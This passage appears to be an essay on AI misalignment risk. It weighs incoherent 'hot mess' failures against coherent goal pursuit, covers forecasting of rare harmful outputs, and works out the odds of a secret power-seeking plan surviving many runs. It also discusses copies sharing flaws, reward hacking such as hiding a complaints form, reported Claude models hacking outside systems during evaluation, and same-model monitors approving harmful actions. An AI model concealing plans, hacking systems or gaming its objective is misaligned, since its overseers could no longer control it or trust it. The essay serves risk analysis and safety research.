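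Lauro Langosco, whom Jakub quotes with approval, prefers to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. People may be a hot mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which are unlikely to appear by accident. An engineer who breaks every New Year's resolution can still spend five years getting a rotor to work. The engineer only needs to be coherent about helicopters for as long as the project lasts, and an AI carrying out a dangerous project would only need the same kind of coherence about that project.

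A mind with several goals can also be dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has criticised pessimists for assuming that AI will obsessively pursue a single narrow goal. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals is irrelevant. He argues that a superintelligence that wants paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks is as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips, and that using a single goal just makes the example easier to explain.

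Yudkowsky's reply covers an AI with many different goals, but not one whose goals change over time. His imaginary AI assigns each object a fixed value, so it can trade clocks against staples without undoing its own work. An AI whose values changed every day might melt down clocks it had made the day before.

A capable agent may also have good reason to leave some of its inconsistencies alone. Suppose they waste a tenth of its effort and would take half a year's work to remove. The agent would need five years to recover that time, so it should leave them alone if its project lasts two years, but remove them first if it wants to go on accumulating something for centuries. Agents with open-ended aims would therefore have the strongest reason to repair themselves, and these are also the agents that most worry people who fear a takeover.

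### One bad run

Some harms don't require a long plan. A single act is enough to delete a hospital's records or tell someone how to make a nerve agent. If one run in 100,000 goes wrong like this and people start 10 million runs a day, about 100 runs will go wrong every day. A test of 1,000 runs would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching such a failure.

Individual runs have already gone wrong in tests. In addition to the AISI exercise, *anthropic has some alignment problems* mentions three occasions when a Claude model started hacking outside systems during an evaluation.

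Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict failures that are too rare to show up in testing. If *p*₁ is the chance that the first request produces a harmful answer, *p*₂ the chance for the second, and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer among *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*).

The chance of a harmful answer varies greatly between requests, and the few most dangerous requests often account for much of the total risk. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated this chance for each request in a small sample, even when it was very low. They then used these estimates to predict the highest chance for any request in a much larger sample.

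Their method assumes that the logarithm of the worst request's chance of producing a harmful answer shrinks by a constant factor whenever the sample grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer one time in 10⁶, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third for 10,000 requests, to about 2.7, and again for 100,000, to about 1.8. The worst of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about one time in 60.

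When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method depends on the test requests resembling the ones people will really make, so it can't detect a danger that appears only in a new kind of use.

Rare failures can still be systematic. A model that handles 10 million requests a day and fails on one in 100,000 will fail about 100 times a day, whether the risk is spread evenly or confined to particular requests. If every request carries the same small risk, running a failed one again will almost always be safe. But rerunning won't help if certain requests trigger the same harmful act every time.

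As agents take on longer jobs, they can also pursue a plan within a single run. Error-incoherence is a poor guide to this danger because it compares separate runs. A model that single-mindedly pursued a different wrong goal in each run would count as highly incoherent, even though people would face a determined opponent in any one of those runs.

David Johnston doubts that a capable system would work like this, because a system that chose its goal at random would have to keep track of its choice. If it lost much of what it knew about yesterday, it would be liable to pick another goal today and end up flailing. This is a good reason to expect trouble over months, but a weaker one over an afternoon, when the agent can still read everything it has done.

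### Plans that outlast one run

A secret attempt to gain power would probably take many runs of an AI. The AI might have to behave well in tests, acquire money or access to computers, and hand the work on to later copies of itself. Sohl-Dickstein's main reason for optimism applies here. If bad behaviour differs between copies and changes over time, one copy's theft doesn't help the next, which may want something else or report the theft.

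If a plan needs 30 runs in a row to continue it, and each does so with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of getting through all 30 is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent.

If each run has a 99 per cent chance of keeping to the plan, the chance that every run does so is 74 per cent. At 50 per cent per run, it is about one in a billion. This calculation assumes that one lapse ruins the plan. A run in which the model steals nothing does little damage, because the next run can carry on, but a run in which it reveals the plan to a user could end it.

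Even rare failures are then a problem for the AI. If it gives the secret away in one run in 100,000, then 10 million runs a day will produce about 100 confessions. People might not believe them, however, since language models say many strange things that aren't true.

One commenter trains models to deny knowing certain facts, to study how well they keep secrets, and expects that people will still be able to extract the facts. The commenter sees no reason for smarter models to do much better, and thinks a model would need a related kind of coherence to pursue a goal without ever admitting it. This is a researcher's guess, and a model with a reason to keep its secret might do better than one that has merely learned to deny something.

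Copies of a model may also fail together. *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Amodei pointing out that AI companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that many systems may derive from a few base models. If each of 1,000 copies independently misbehaves on 1 per cent of days, about ten misbehave on a typical day, perhaps for different reasons. If they share a flaw that a particular kind of news story triggers on 1 per cent of days, all 1,000 misbehave on those days. The average number misbehaving per day is the same, but in the second case the copies could pursue the same aim without having to agree on it.

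Amodei expects some AI misbehaviour to be coherent and persistent, partly because models become more coherent as they learn to finish longer tasks. He adds that even a small fraction of misaligned copies might do great damage with technologies that favour attackers over defenders. He therefore worries about deliberate AI misbehaviour, even though he rejects the idea of an AI with a single obsession.

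### Badly chosen goals

An AI can cause consistent harm without developing a goal of its own. A company might train an AI to reduce customer complaints and find that it hides the complaints form. Every copy would do this every day, because the training rewarded it.

Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from a badly chosen objective will come to dominate as models improve. Suppose a model has a bias of 0.5, of which 0.2 is a departure from its training objective and 0.3 comes from a badly chosen objective. If its variance is 0.75, its total error is 0.5² + 0.75 = 1, and its error-incoherence is 0.75. Perfect training would remove the variance and the first part of the bias. The remaining error would be 0.3² = 0.09, all of it systematic, so error-incoherence would fall to 0.

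*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that such failures get worse as AI gets better. Under conditions the paper describes as natural, virtually any objective that scores an AI by the outcomes it brings about leads to catastrophe if the AI is capable enough, and the danger comes from the AI's extraordinary competence. Training an AI to imitate people is an alternative, but the main attraction of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do.

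The argument doesn't require the AI to want anything its developers didn't reward. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes a sudden loss of control in which a single AI needn't intend the catastrophe but must be competent enough to make and carry out the plans that cause it. A hot mess that couldn't follow a plan through therefore couldn't cause this kind of disaster.

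### Accidents or adversaries

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They therefore want more work on preventing unpredictable accidents, and on badly specified goals and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. They consider it relatively less important to align and constrain a perfect optimiser.

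RobertM objects that this advice depends on the claim that larger models don't become more coherent, which he thinks the experiments contradict. The results on size are mixed, so they are a weak basis for moving researchers from one problem to another. But the case for choosing training goals carefully doesn't depend on those results, since a badly chosen goal does consistent harm whether larger models become more or less coherent.

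People who fear a coherent AI with the wrong goal put more weight on safety measures taken before deployment. In the loss-of-control scenario from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, most of the measures come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. Once a superintelligent system is carrying out a plan against people, those people may have no chance to learn from the accident.

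The share of failures that are random isn't enough to decide how to divide effort between preventing random failures and preventing consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, because failures differ so much in cost. If an AI service makes 9,900 random slips a year, costing $1,000 each, they cost $9.9 million in total. If it also fails 100 times a year by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, at $1 million each, those failures cost $100 million, although they are only 1 per cent of all failures.

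Some precautions help with both problems. Requiring approval before an agent does anything irreversible could stop a distracted agent as well as a hostile one, but it matters who approves. A second copy of the same model may catch a random slip, but if both copies have the same wrong goal, it may approve a harmful action.
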